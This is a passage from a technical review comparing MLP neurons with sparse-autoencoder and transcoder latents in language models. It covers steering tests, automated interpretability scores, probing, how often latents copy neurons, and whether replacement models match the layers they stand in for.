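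Their method alters the prompt by deleting or replacing words, computes an attribution graph for each version, and ranks the units by their average contribution. It then adds units one at a time, fixing each at 6.5 times its highest observed activation, and keeps a unit only if the model then produces the original token for more of the altered prompts. Once the model does so for 90% of them, the method removes any unnecessary units from the set.

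| Task | Units | Average number | How often the token stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | WASD | 1.5 | 91.9% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | top 3 in the attribution graph | 3 | 46.4% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | top 10 in the attribution graph | 10 | 31.0% |
| Factual completion | WASD | 2.8 | 92.6% |
| Factual completion | top 3 in the attribution graph | 3 | 48.0% |
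| Factual completion | top 10 in the attribution graph | 10 | 50.3% |

The method also found units that made the model continue English text in Chinese in 89.4% of cases. Asking for Chinese in the prompt worked in 60.4%, and fixing the top five units from the attribution graph worked in 14.8%.

If a latent's highest activation is 2.0, WASD holds it at 13, far outside its normal range. A latent that strongly promotes the word "Paris" could then force that answer on almost any prompt, however the model normally retrieves it. A faithful circuit has to reproduce the behaviour with its units at the values the model computes, so these numbers don't show that two or three latents are enough to explain how the model recalls a fact. Part of the gap between WASD and the attribution graph also comes from the design of the comparison, because WASD selects units by the same kind of test that it uses to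 judge them. The results do show that a high attribution score is a poor guide to which latents can control an output when held this far above their normal values.

Yu and colleagues did not run the search on MLP neurons. Running it on Gemma-2-2B's neurons would show whether latents have any advantage for this kind of control.

### The results by task

| Task and source | Model | Units | How they chose the units | Outcome | Neurons and latents on the same model? |
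|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation classifier (Marks and colleagues) | Pythia-70M | latents; output and stream coordinates | integrated gradients | 55 latents removed 89% of the dependence on gender, and 55 coordinates removed 38% | yes, but not with actual neurons |
| State capitals (Arora and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | neurons | RelP, then by hand | 257 neurons; steering five of six groups changed the answer | no; similar to latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
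| Harmful medical advice (Arora and colleagues, ADAG) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | neurons | RelP, then automatic grouping | groups that steering can control | no |
| Addition, by digit (Arora and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | neurons | RelP | at least one neuron for every last digit | no; similar to latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Addition, one layer (Feucht and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | neurons | output weights | 86.4% accuracy with 28 neurons left in the layer, 24.1% without them | no |
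| Antonyms (Arora and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | neurons | RelP | neurons for language, meaning and scale, but none for "opposite" | no; similar to latents in a Claude model |
| User's gender (Arora and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | neurons | RelP | relevant neurons for all three answers | no |
| Sentiment and facts (Yu and colleagues) | Gemma-2-2B | probably transcoder latents | attribution graph, then search | 1.5 to 2.8 units kept the token the same in about 92% of cases | no |

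## Are neurons as easy to interpret as latents?

A small circuit explains little unless people can tell what its units respond to. Arora and colleagues used machine-written descriptions to group their capitals neurons, and researchers use such descriptions to compare how interpretable neurons and latents are. Neurons are about as interpretable as latents at their strongest activations, but less so over the rest of their range. Latents are also far better at singling out very narrow concepts, such as a particular pair of words.

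### How automated interpretability works

In automated interpretability, one language model, the explainer, receives texts that activate a unit and describes what they have in common. To test the description, a second model, the scorer, uses it to predict where the unit is active in new texts. Bills and colleagues (2023) introduced the method for the neurons of GPT-2. In their test, called simulation, the scorer predicted the activation on every token, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

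*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed yes-or-no tests that take far less compute. In detection, the scorer decides whether the unit is active anywhere in a passage. If it recognises 80 of 100 active passages and wrongly accepts 10 of 100 inactive ones, it is right 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In fuzzing, the scorer sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the description.

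Fuzzing and detection reveal different errors in a description. If a latent is active on "the" only in legal texts, a description that mentions the word but not the law would score well in fuzzing, because the marked tokens fit, and badly in detection, because nearly every passage contains "the". When people rated 81 descriptions, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. Automated scores are therefore a useful but rough substitute for human judgement.

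The choice of texts also affects the descriptions. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on a latent's strongest activations were specific but missed many weaker activations. Descriptions based on the whole range covered more activations but could be too vague to be useful.

These tests all concern when a unit is active, but some units are easier to describe by their effect on the output. For example, one latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. It may therefore still be possible to explain the role of a low-scoring unit in a circuit.

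### Scores for neurons and latents

Paulo and colleagues found that SAE latents had significantly higher interpretability scores than neurons. Counting only the most active neurons on each token raised the neurons' scores, but they remained well below the latents' scores.

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much smaller gap. They used SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, which scores descriptions by detection. These are the results for one middle layer of each model:

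| Units | Gemma-2-2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Transcoder latents | 0.790 | – |
| Neurons, ten most active per token | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.679 | 0.656 |

Neurons with random weights score well above 0.5, so they are a better baseline than chance. In Gemma, SAE latents score 0.103 above this baseline, the ten most active neurons 0.093, and all neurons only 0.031. Keeping only the top ten probably helps because it sets most small positive activations to zero. Ye and colleagues count a neuron as active whenever its activation is above zero, and a short description can hardly predict every small positive value.

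The threshold also discards most of what the layer computes. The ten most active neurons account for 16% of the variance of the MLP output in Gemma and 24% in Llama, compared with 70% and 59% for the SAEs. The finding that neurons are about as easy to interpret as latents therefore applies only to a small, readable part of the neurons' activity.

One of the researchers also inspected 50 units of each kind from Gemma without knowing which kind each was. They could interpret 14 of the neurons, 18 of the neurons with the threshold, 15 of the SAE latents and 27 of the transcoder latents. Most of the transcoder's advantage came from latents for surface patterns, such as a particular word. With one judge and 50 units per group, the small differences mean little, but the transcoder's lead over ordinary neurons is probably too large to be chance. The researcher could not interpret 70% of the SAE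 latents, even though their average automated score was 0.78.

SAEBench also includes a test based on the occupation classifier from the previous section, this time with actual neurons. It measures how well ablating 20 units removes an unwanted association, such as gender, with 1 as a perfect score. SAE latents scored 0.170 in Gemma and 0.219 in Llama, while neurons scored 0.041 and 0.048. This suggests that latents keep some of their advantage on that task. But Ye and colleagues call these scores highly unstable, and in Llama a layer with random weights scored slightly higher than the real neurons.

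How a model is trained also affects how readable its neurons are. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes models trained with a TopK rule that keeps most neurons at zero. Their neurons had an average score of 0.866, compared with 0.605 in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss and 0.667 in one with the same number of neurons.

### High scores without reading the description

A high score doesn't prove that a description is good. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) studied fuzzing scores for GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts descriptions of units. In an active passage, the software marks only tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's peak. In an inactive passage, it marks as many tokens as have any activation, however weak, in an average active passage. Inactive passages therefore have more marks, an average of 3.6 compared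 with 1.9 in active passages.

Chen wrote a rule that only checks whether a passage has the number of marks used for inactive passages, and ignores the description and the text. The rule scored 0.969, while the language models that had the descriptions scored 0.838.

The language models don't seem to have used this shortcut. Their answers did not follow the number of marks, and when Chen retested one model without the cue, its score did not change. The scores may therefore still rank units correctly, even though a score of 0.84 means little by itself. The shortcut also can't explain the results of Ye and colleagues, because the passages in SAEBench's detection test have no marks.

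### Why each sign of a gated neuron is a separate unit

A neuron can look harder to interpret than it is if one description has to cover both its positive and negative activations. A gated neuron's activation is SiLU(g) × u, where g is its gate side and u is its up side. When g = 3, the activation is about 8.6 for u = 3 and about −8.6 for u = −3. When g = −3, the same values of u give activations of only about 0.4 in size. Strong activations of either sign therefore need a positive gate.

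For large g, the activation is roughly g × u, so its gradient with respect to the input is roughly

u w_gate + g w_up

When u = g, this points along w_gate + w_up, so moving the input in that direction makes the activation more positive. When u = −g, moving the input along w_gate − w_up makes the activation more negative. The dot product of these two directions is |w_gate|² − |w_up|², so if the two weight vectors have the same length, the directions are perpendicular, and positive and negative activations can respond to unrelated things.

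A neuron's positive and negative activations have opposite effects on the output, because a negative activation subtracts the neuron's output direction from the residual stream. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that strong positive and strong negative activations were about equally common. It therefore counts each sign as a separate unit, which gives 20,480 units for the 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B.

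### Sort evals

A sort eval tests whether a unit's activations form a recognisable pattern, without using a description of the unit. A judge model receives ten excerpts that activate unit A, ten that activate unit B, and one more that activates one of the two. It then picks which unit the last excerpt activates. Random guessing would be right half the time.

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran 500 trials per setting on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents when the ten excerpts were the ones that activated a unit most strongly. They did noticeably worse than latents when the excerpts came from ten equal bands across a unit's whole activation range.

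This test can't penalise a clear unit for a badly written description, but units with a few distinct meanings can still score well. If a neuron responds equally often to baseball and to French, ten random excerpts have about a 99.8% chance of including both, so the judge can match a new baseball excerpt to this neuron as long as the other unit has nothing to do with baseball. Good results at the strongest activations therefore don't prove that neurons have a single meaning at those activations.

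A neuron's meanings are often quite clear once separated. Neuron 5039 in the same layer, for example, activates positively on "red", "transparent", "display" and "redirect". For each of 50 random neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski took the strongest few thousand activations and grouped them into 16 clusters by which other neurons were active at the same time. Given a new excerpt and two clusters, a judge chose the correct cluster in 93% of cases.

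In circuit work, a neuron's label may therefore depend on the prompt. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on the prompt and a maximum of 20, a description of its strongest activations may not explain its role on that prompt. A latent's description is more likely to apply across its whole activation range.

### Can a single unit detect a concept?

Sparse probing tests whether a classifier can detect a property of a text from one unit or a few. Shabalin and Piotrowski used 113 yes-or-no tasks about properties such as sentiment, language and toxicity. For each task, they chose the unit whose average activation differed most between the two classes of training texts. They then trained a classifier on that unit alone and measured its AUROC on new texts.

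| Model | One neuron | One transcoder latent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.856 | 0.845 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.854 | 0.832 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.851 | 0.806 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.833 | 0.794 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.811 | 0.762 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.834 | 0.792 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.851 | 0.780 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.847 | 0.802 |

Neurons matched or beat latents in all eight models. The gap shrank when the classifier could use more units. In a second set of results for Gemma 3 4B, neurons scored 0.877 and latents 0.849 with one unit, and neurons scored 0.919 and latents 0.907 with sixteen.

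Ye and colleagues got a slightly different result on the SAEBench probing test, where SAE latents scored a little higher than neurons in Gemma-2-2B (0.846 against 0.827) and about the same in Llama 3.1 8B (0.879 against 0.876). They tested a single layer, while Shabalin and Piotrowski used the best layer for each task. Keeping only the ten most active neurons lowered the neuron score in Gemma to 0.768, so the threshold that makes neurons easier to describe also removes information a probe can use.

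A high probe score doesn't show that a unit represents the concept. A latent that is active on 40% of the texts with some property and never on other texts has an AUROC of only 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. This is because AUROC compares texts with the property to texts without it, and in 60% of these comparisons the latent is zero on both texts, which counts as half. A neuron whose activations follow a bell curve and are 1.5 standard deviations higher on average when the property is present has an AUROC of about 0.86, even if its strongest activations are on something different.

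### Word pairs

Shabalin and Piotrowski saw this problem when they tested 1,500 word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors". Half the texts for each pair contained both words together. The rest contained only the first word or only the second at the relevant position, so a unit that responded to just one word would do badly. They searched the first six layers for the best single unit and checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the pair.

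| Model and units | AUROC of one unit in the first layer | Strongest text contains the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.891 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder latents | 0.988 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.946 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder latents | 0.992 | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, expert neurons | 0.902 | 20.1% |

The neurons' AUROCs were fairly high, but almost none of the chosen neurons responded most strongly to the pair. For example, a neuron for government programmes could separate "social security" from both "national security" and "social media" without being specific to the phrase. Using eight neurons instead of one raised the AUROC in Gemma's first layer to 0.991, so a combination of neurons can identify the pair even when no single neuron could be labelled with it.

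The last column reports a strict test, because a neuron might respond to the pair at a lower activation. The results also depend on how researchers train the transcoder. The 21.7% for Qwen comes from a variant trained so that smaller parts of its dictionary also work by themselves. An ordinary TopK transcoder had a similar AUROC but matched only 2.6% of the pairs.

Part of the reason is the number of units. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 11,614 word pairs common enough to test, and a layer of Gemma 3 4B has only 20,480 units, even counting each sign separately. The transcoder has about 262,000 latents. The last row of the table, for a mixture-of-experts model, fits this explanation. In this model, each token uses only a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Each layer has 128 experts of 704 neurons, or 90,112 neurons in total. But this is only one model, and it differs from the others in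 more than its number of neurons.

Latents are therefore likely to be more useful than neurons when a circuit depends on particular phrases, especially in early layers. Subject-verb agreement depends on the much broader distinction between singular and plural, which may be one reason neurons do so well on it.

### Grouping units by machine

A graph with dozens or hundreds of nodes is hard to understand even when every unit has a good description. Researchers therefore group units with similar roles, and doing this by hand can take one to two hours per graph. Two recent methods, including ADAG, automate the grouping.

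Arora and colleagues based ADAG's groups on input tokens and output logits because the text immediately around a neuron's activation often doesn't explain it. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain neurons well only in the first three layers.

ADAG then describes each group's inputs and outputs separately. It generates several candidate descriptions and keeps the one that best predicts the group's scores. On the capitals task, Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with human labels for eight groups, using the correlation between predicted and actual scores. For inputs, the average correlation was 0.774 with ADAG's descriptions and 0.779 with the human labels. For outputs, it was 0.812 with ADAG's descriptions and 0.648 with the human labels. The comparison somewhat favours ADAG, because it selects its descriptions by the same measure.

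Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method. They gave GPT-5 mini the description of every transcoder latent in a graph and told it to group the latents. This cost about five cents for a graph with 40 to 80 latents. They tested the method on Gemma-2-2B with 100 questions about the capital of the state or country that contains a given city. In 97 of the graphs, the method produced a group for the state or country, which the question never named. Suppressing this group made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely.

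They also compared the method's groups with human groupings of 15 graphs. Given a group's description, a judge model had to pick the one latent out of ten that belonged to the group. It was right 80.8% of the time for machine groups of about the same size as the human ones, and 66.6% for the human groups. Some of this advantage comes from the test's design, because the method forms its groups from the same kind of written description that the test uses. When the judge had to match texts to groups instead, it was about as accurate for both (81.7% and 81.8%).

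Patel and colleagues then repeated the capitals test with neurons, describing positive and negative activations separately. This compares neurons and latents on the same model and questions.

| Units | Average number in a graph | Number grouped | Share grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 148.1 | 32.1 | 21.6% |
| Transcoder latents | 44.6 | 26.8 | 60.2% |

On a question about Burlington, for example, the latents included a group for Vermont but the neurons did not. Patel and colleagues take the lower share of neurons grouped as a sign that many neurons have no clear concept. But they kept more than three times as many neurons as latents to get similar numbers of grouped units. The extra neurons have lower attribution scores and are probably less relevant to the question. The method also leaves out units that can be described but are judged irrelevant, such as those for grammar, so 21.6%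 is not the share of interpretable neurons. Still, someone using neurons would have to sort through about 148 of them to find roughly as many useful units as among 45 latents.

Readable descriptions can also miss how a model reaches its answer. When Patel and colleagues applied their method to the latents for about 200 addition problems, only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names describing a step in the arithmetic. Most names referred to digits, symbols or numbers in general. The groups still did well on the automated tests, and the judge picked the right latent out of ten in 87% of cases. Arora and colleagues had used attribution scores rather than descriptions to find their last-digit neurons.

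## Do learned latents add anything that the neurons lack?

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 public transcoders with the MLPs they replace and found that many of the latents that are active most often are close copies of neurons. Some of the other latents, such as those for particular word pairs, don't match any single neuron. But it is less clear whether the other latents show how the MLP works, and the evidence depends partly on how researchers trained the transcoder.

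### Latents that copy neurons

To compare a latent with a gated neuron, we can treat each sign of the neuron as a separate unit, with w_gate + w_up as the input weights for positive activations and w_gate − w_up for negative ones. The comparison uses the cosine similarity of the weights:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they have the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. A latent is neuron-aligned if there is a single neuron for which the cosine between the latent's input weights and the neuron's input weights, and the cosine between their output weights, are both above a threshold. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these latents neuron features and use thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7. A latent with cosines of 0.95 and 0.40 would fail because 0.40 is too low. The weight vectors in Gemma 3 4B have 2,560 coordinates, and two random vectors of that length typically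 have a cosine of about 0.02, so a latent is unlikely to pass either threshold by chance.

The table shows how common these latents are about two-thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6. The last column is their share of all latent activations.

| Model | Latents in the layer | Neuron-aligned share of latents | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 262,000 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
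| Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 262,000 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 164,000 | 4.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 164,000 | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 16.2% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (cross-layer) | 32,000 | 13.0% | 38.0% |

The last two columns differ so much because neuron-aligned latents are active far more often. In Gemma 3 4B, the average neuron-aligned latent is active about 18 times as often as the average other latent, or about 12 times excluding latents that are never active.

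Neuron-aligned latents are less common in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, their share of activations rises from almost nothing in the first layers to over half by the middle of the model. With a threshold of 0.7, they account for 10 to 46% of activations in the first half of the layers and 14 to 59% in the second half, where their share exceeds 50% in seven of the 13 transcoders. Qwen 3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B are exceptions, with a lower share in the second half.

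These copies are also common in attribution graphs. In the last third of the layers, they make up at least 40% of the latents in the graphs for eight of nine transcoders, and about 38% for the ninth. Keeping only the most influential latents doesn't reduce this share much, so many of the copies are influential.

Similar weights don't guarantee similar activations, so Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested how well a neuron's activation predicts whether the matching latent is active. They used pairs whose output weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, the median score was 0.996 for pairs whose input weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, but only 0.224 for pairs where it was between 0.3 and 0.5. Similar output weights alone are therefore not enough to show that a latent copies a neuron.

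Even a latent that closely copies a neuron is not identical to it. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron-aligned latent is active about a third as often as its neuron ranks among the 32 most active neurons. The transcoder thus seems to apply a stricter threshold, which removes many of the weaker activations that make neurons hard to describe. This could help researchers, although ignoring the neuron's weaker activations might work as well.

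### Do the other latents match the MLP's computation?

A transcoder can match an MLP's output but compute it differently. Suppose an MLP returns its first input, and the first and second inputs are always equal in the training data. A transcoder that returns the second input has no error on this data, but it gives the wrong answer when someone changes only one input.

The Jacobian can detect this. It is a matrix of the rates at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. In the example, the MLP's Jacobian is (1, 0) and the transcoder's is (0, 1), so their cosine is zero although their outputs match perfectly. For a transcoder with input weights e_i and output weights v_i, the Jacobian is a sum over the active latents:

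J = v_1 e_1ᵀ + v_2 e_2ᵀ + …

A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum of matrices, one per latent, so leaving out some latents shows how much the others contribute. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobian of the whole Gemma Scope transcoder had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron-aligned latents alone also reached about 0.3, while the remaining latents reached only about 0.05. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept the same number of top neurons instead, the match was better than the transcoder's by 0.1 to 0.2 in the later layers of all six Gemma Scope transcoders they tested.

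A latent that merges neurons can do as well on this test as one that copies a single neuron, even though the MLP's Jacobian is itself a sum with one term per neuron. Suppose two neurons have perpendicular input directions and perpendicular output directions, and contribute equally to the Jacobian. A latent that copies one of them has a cosine of 0.71 with the total, and so does a latent whose input and output weights are the sums of both neurons' weights. The low score of 0.05 is therefore evidence that the other latents don't capture the layer's response to small changes.

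However, 0.3 is not a good match either, so even the copies reproduce only part of that response. The test also doesn't measure the effect of switching a latent off completely, and it covers only JumpReLU transcoders.

### Which latents reappear after retraining?

If a latent corresponds to something in the model, it should appear again in a second training run. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, starting the two in each pair from different random weights. They counted a latent as recurring if the other transcoder had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was above 0.7 for both sets of weights. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

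| Latents in the transcoder | Recurring latents | Neuron-aligned latents that recur | Other latents that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 94% | 9% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 91% | 1% |

Nearly all the latents that copy neurons recur, but almost none of the others do. Enlarging the dictionary from 256,000 latents to a million adds only 1,600 that recur, so it doesn't seem to help much.

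The result was very different for JumpReLU transcoders, the type used in Gemma Scope. With 262,000 latents, about 67,000 recurred in both runs but only 13,000 were neuron-aligned, so at least 54,000 recurred without being copies of a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge these latents but do not explain them. Unless JumpReLU training produces the same artefacts each time, these latents contradict the broad claim in their abstract that only neuron-aligned latents have a stable counterpart in the MLP.

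A latent's failure to recur doesn't prove that it is an artefact either. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that even a perfectly stable dictionary can leave the choice of active latents undetermined. For example, an SAE might be allowed to use two directions from a dictionary containing (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). It can write the vector (2, 1) as 2 times the first plus 1 times the second, or as about 2.12 times the third plus 0.71 times the fourth. Both descriptions are exact and use two directions, so reconstruction error can't be used to choose between them.

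Nelson and colleagues also made SAEs more stable with small changes to their design and training, such as allowing latents to have negative activations. So some of the differences between runs come from the method. Even a network with the right structure can miss many neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new gated MLP of the same width to imitate a layer of Gemma 3 4B, it recovered only 72.6% of the original neurons at the 0.7 threshold.

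### How much comes from the starting weights?

In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 latents, the input weights of neuron-aligned latents ended up almost perpendicular to their random starting directions. The other latents moved much less, with a median cosine of 0.48 between their initial and final input weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this to suggest that the other latents are somewhat arbitrary. But in a JumpReLU transcoder, most active latents moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they were neuron-aligned.

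The slow movement may also cause the cosine test to miss some copies in TopK transcoders. A random starting direction is almost perpendicular to every neuron. If a latent's input weights still have a cosine of 0.8 with their starting direction, their cosine with any neuron can be at most about 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Such a latent would fail the test even if everything it learned came from one neuron.

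Starting from neuron directions has the opposite effect. When Shabalin and Piotrowski did this, the share of latents whose input weights had a cosine above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. This shows that transcoders with very different input weights can learn to approximate the same layer. It doesn't show that 92% of latents naturally correspond to neurons, since training may have left many of them near where they began.

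Many latents that fail the test are still related to neurons. When a latent in the smaller-activation version of Gemma Scope was active, the neuron with the most similar weights was among the 128 most active neurons 63% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. At least one of the next three closest neurons was in that group 75% of the time. Some of these latents might therefore represent combinations of a few neurons, which would be a useful addition to the neurons.

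### Line breaks, addition and the colour red

Three case studies show how transcoders handle neurons that matter for a particular task. In the first, Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Gemma 3 4B passages of *Pride and Prejudice* wrapped to fixed widths and looked for latents that track the number of characters since the last line break. Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had found similar latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the count helps the model predict when to start a new line.

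In layer 20, seven of the eight clearest latents had a matching neuron that was most active at about the same position in the line, but this sample is small and selected. Across all layers, only 27 (19%) of the 142 latents that passed an initial filter for a single peak were neuron-aligned. The filter also accepted latents with broad, indistinct peaks, so 19% probably understates the share of real character counters that are neuron-aligned.

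The evidence from addition tasks is stronger because it includes interventions. Feucht and colleagues had traced the sum to 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. Shabalin and Piotrowski used the same test of output weights to choose latents from transcoders for that layer, and 87 latents passed in the widest public transcoder. The two researchers then subtracted the selected latents' contributions from the MLP output and measured the model's accuracy.

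| What they removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 latents | 30.6% |
| The 63 latents with output weights closest to a neuron's | 75.2% |
| The other 24 latents | no noticeable change |

Removing all 87 latents does nearly as much damage as removing the 28 neurons, so the transcoder captures much the same mechanism. Removing only the 63 closest latents lowers accuracy by 19 points, while removing all 87 lowers it by 64, so the other 24 make a large difference once the 63 are gone. These results don't fully support Shabalin and Piotrowski's conclusion that only the 63 matter and that the other 24 are probably artefacts. The 24 may carry a weaker copy of the same signal, which is enough to keep the model accurate on many problems.

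Latents could add units that are more specific than the neurons, such as one that responds only to "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and found three relevant neurons in layer 22, none of them specific to the colour. One responds to both "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-looking tokens such as "ted" and "teddy". In the Gemma Scope transcoder, the latents in the graph were mostly copies of these neurons, and one also responded to both "red" and "transparent".

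A TopK transcoder that they trained themselves did better. Two of its latents had only "red" among their strongest activations, and their output weights were close to combinations of four neurons. For one of them, the approximate combination was

0.68 × (red or transparent) + 0.38 × (colours) + 0.15 × (rid, rig or rip) + 0.09 × (words with R)

The neurons' combined output had a cosine of 0.85 with the latent's output weights, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. The latent thus gives a single, readable unit for a concept that the model seems to spread over several neurons. However, this comes from only one prompt, and the public transcoder did not learn the same unit.

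### Replacing the MLPs

If latents capture more of the computation than neurons do, a model that uses only a few latents per layer should work better than one that uses only a few neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an 18-layer model, setting neurons to zero when their activations were below a threshold. Both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders did much better than the neurons on measures of reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability.

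Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same when they kept the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B and zeroed the rest. The reconstruction error was larger than the variance of the MLP output, so predicting the average output every time would have been better. This is probably due to an extra normalisation step after each MLP in Gemma 3. They then trained a linear correction for each layer:

corrected output = W × (output of the kept neurons) + b

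After this correction, the neurons gave a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, meaning the model's next-token probabilities stayed closer to the original's. The same was true of other models. But the neurons still had a higher reconstruction error.

Reconstruction error and KL divergence can rank approximations differently because later layers may not use everything in the MLP output. Suppose the true output is (3, 4) and only the first coordinate affects the next token. An approximation of (3, 0) has a squared error equal to 64% of the output's squared length but leaves the prediction unchanged. An approximation of (2, 4) has an error of only 4% but changes the prediction, so it has the lower reconstruction error and the higher KL divergence.

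Reconstruction error and KL divergence can also move in opposite directions for transcoders. In one test, starting the latents at neuron directions raised the unexplained variance from 19.5% to 20.9% but lowered the KL divergence from 1.29 to 1.16. A lower reconstruction error therefore does not prove that latents capture more of what the model uses.

The correction makes the comparison fairer in one way but less fair in another. Keeping only a few neurons changes the typical size and direction of the MLP output, and without a correction this could hide how much useful information the neurons contain. The correction is also small. For Gemma 3 4B, W has 6.6 million weights per layer, about 0.5% as many as a transcoder with 262,000 latents.

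But W was trained partly to reduce KL divergence, which gives the neurons an advantage on that measure because the transcoders did not get this extra training. W also changes the neurons' output directions, so they are no longer exactly the model's own neurons. A fair test would give the transcoders a similar correction. Without that test, the result shows that a small set of neurons contains most of the information needed for good predictions, but not that neurons are better than latents.

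Latents do better on a third measure, the replacement score, which Ameisen and colleagues designed for attribution graphs. It is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes. For example, if a logit gets 80% of its input from a latent and 20% from an error node, and the latent gets half of its input from tokens and half from another error node, the score is 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40.

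With 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. A higher score means that a graph leaves less unexplained, which helps in tracing a circuit, but it doesn't measure whether the connections in the graph match the original model's. Using all the neurons gives a perfect score of 1.0, so the transcoders' advantage is that they need fewer active units.

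### Tests with known units

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows the right units in advance. *Sparse Transformer* avoids this problem with a five-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at each token. The MLP output is therefore a sum of eight known directions, which is the structure that SAEs are designed to recover.

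The experiment used an SAE and a transcoder trained on the third layer, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. The cosine between a neuron's output weights and the closest latent averaged 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The closest of 8,192 random directions would have a cosine of roughly 0.23. The transcoder also had about a quarter of the SAE's reconstruction error.

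The transcoder outperformed the SAE both when it shared the design of the MLP it imitates and when it didn't, so the shared design is unlikely to be the only reason for its lead. With four active latents, for example, where the designs differed, the transcoder scored 0.661 and the SAE 0.378. This supports the idea that learning a layer's input-output behaviour recovers its units better than learning to reconstruct its output.

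This is an advantage of transcoders over SAEs, though, not over neurons. The neurons are the correct units here, so the best possible transcoder would copy them. Even with the right number of latents, the transcoder only partially matched the neurons.

A second experiment in the same paper, in which a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons was trained to imitate the sparse layer, is more favourable to learned latents. Each dense neuron combined the roles of roughly 150 sparse neurons, including unrelated ones for body parts and expressions of time. If ordinary language models compress their features in this way, their neurons are mixtures of features that a good dictionary could separate. The next step would be to train a transcoder on the dense MLP and check whether it recovers the original 8,192 neurons.

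### Random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) also began with known features. They generated vectors with 100 coordinates from 3,200 random directions, about 20 of which were active at a time, and made some directions much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43% of the directions, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its inputs well even when its dictionary is mostly wrong.

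They then compared ordinary SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B with versions in which some weights stayed random. One version froze the latents' output directions at their random starting values, and another froze the input weights. A third let the output directions change, but only while their cosine with the starting direction was at least 0.8.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random baseline |
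|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a probe | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |
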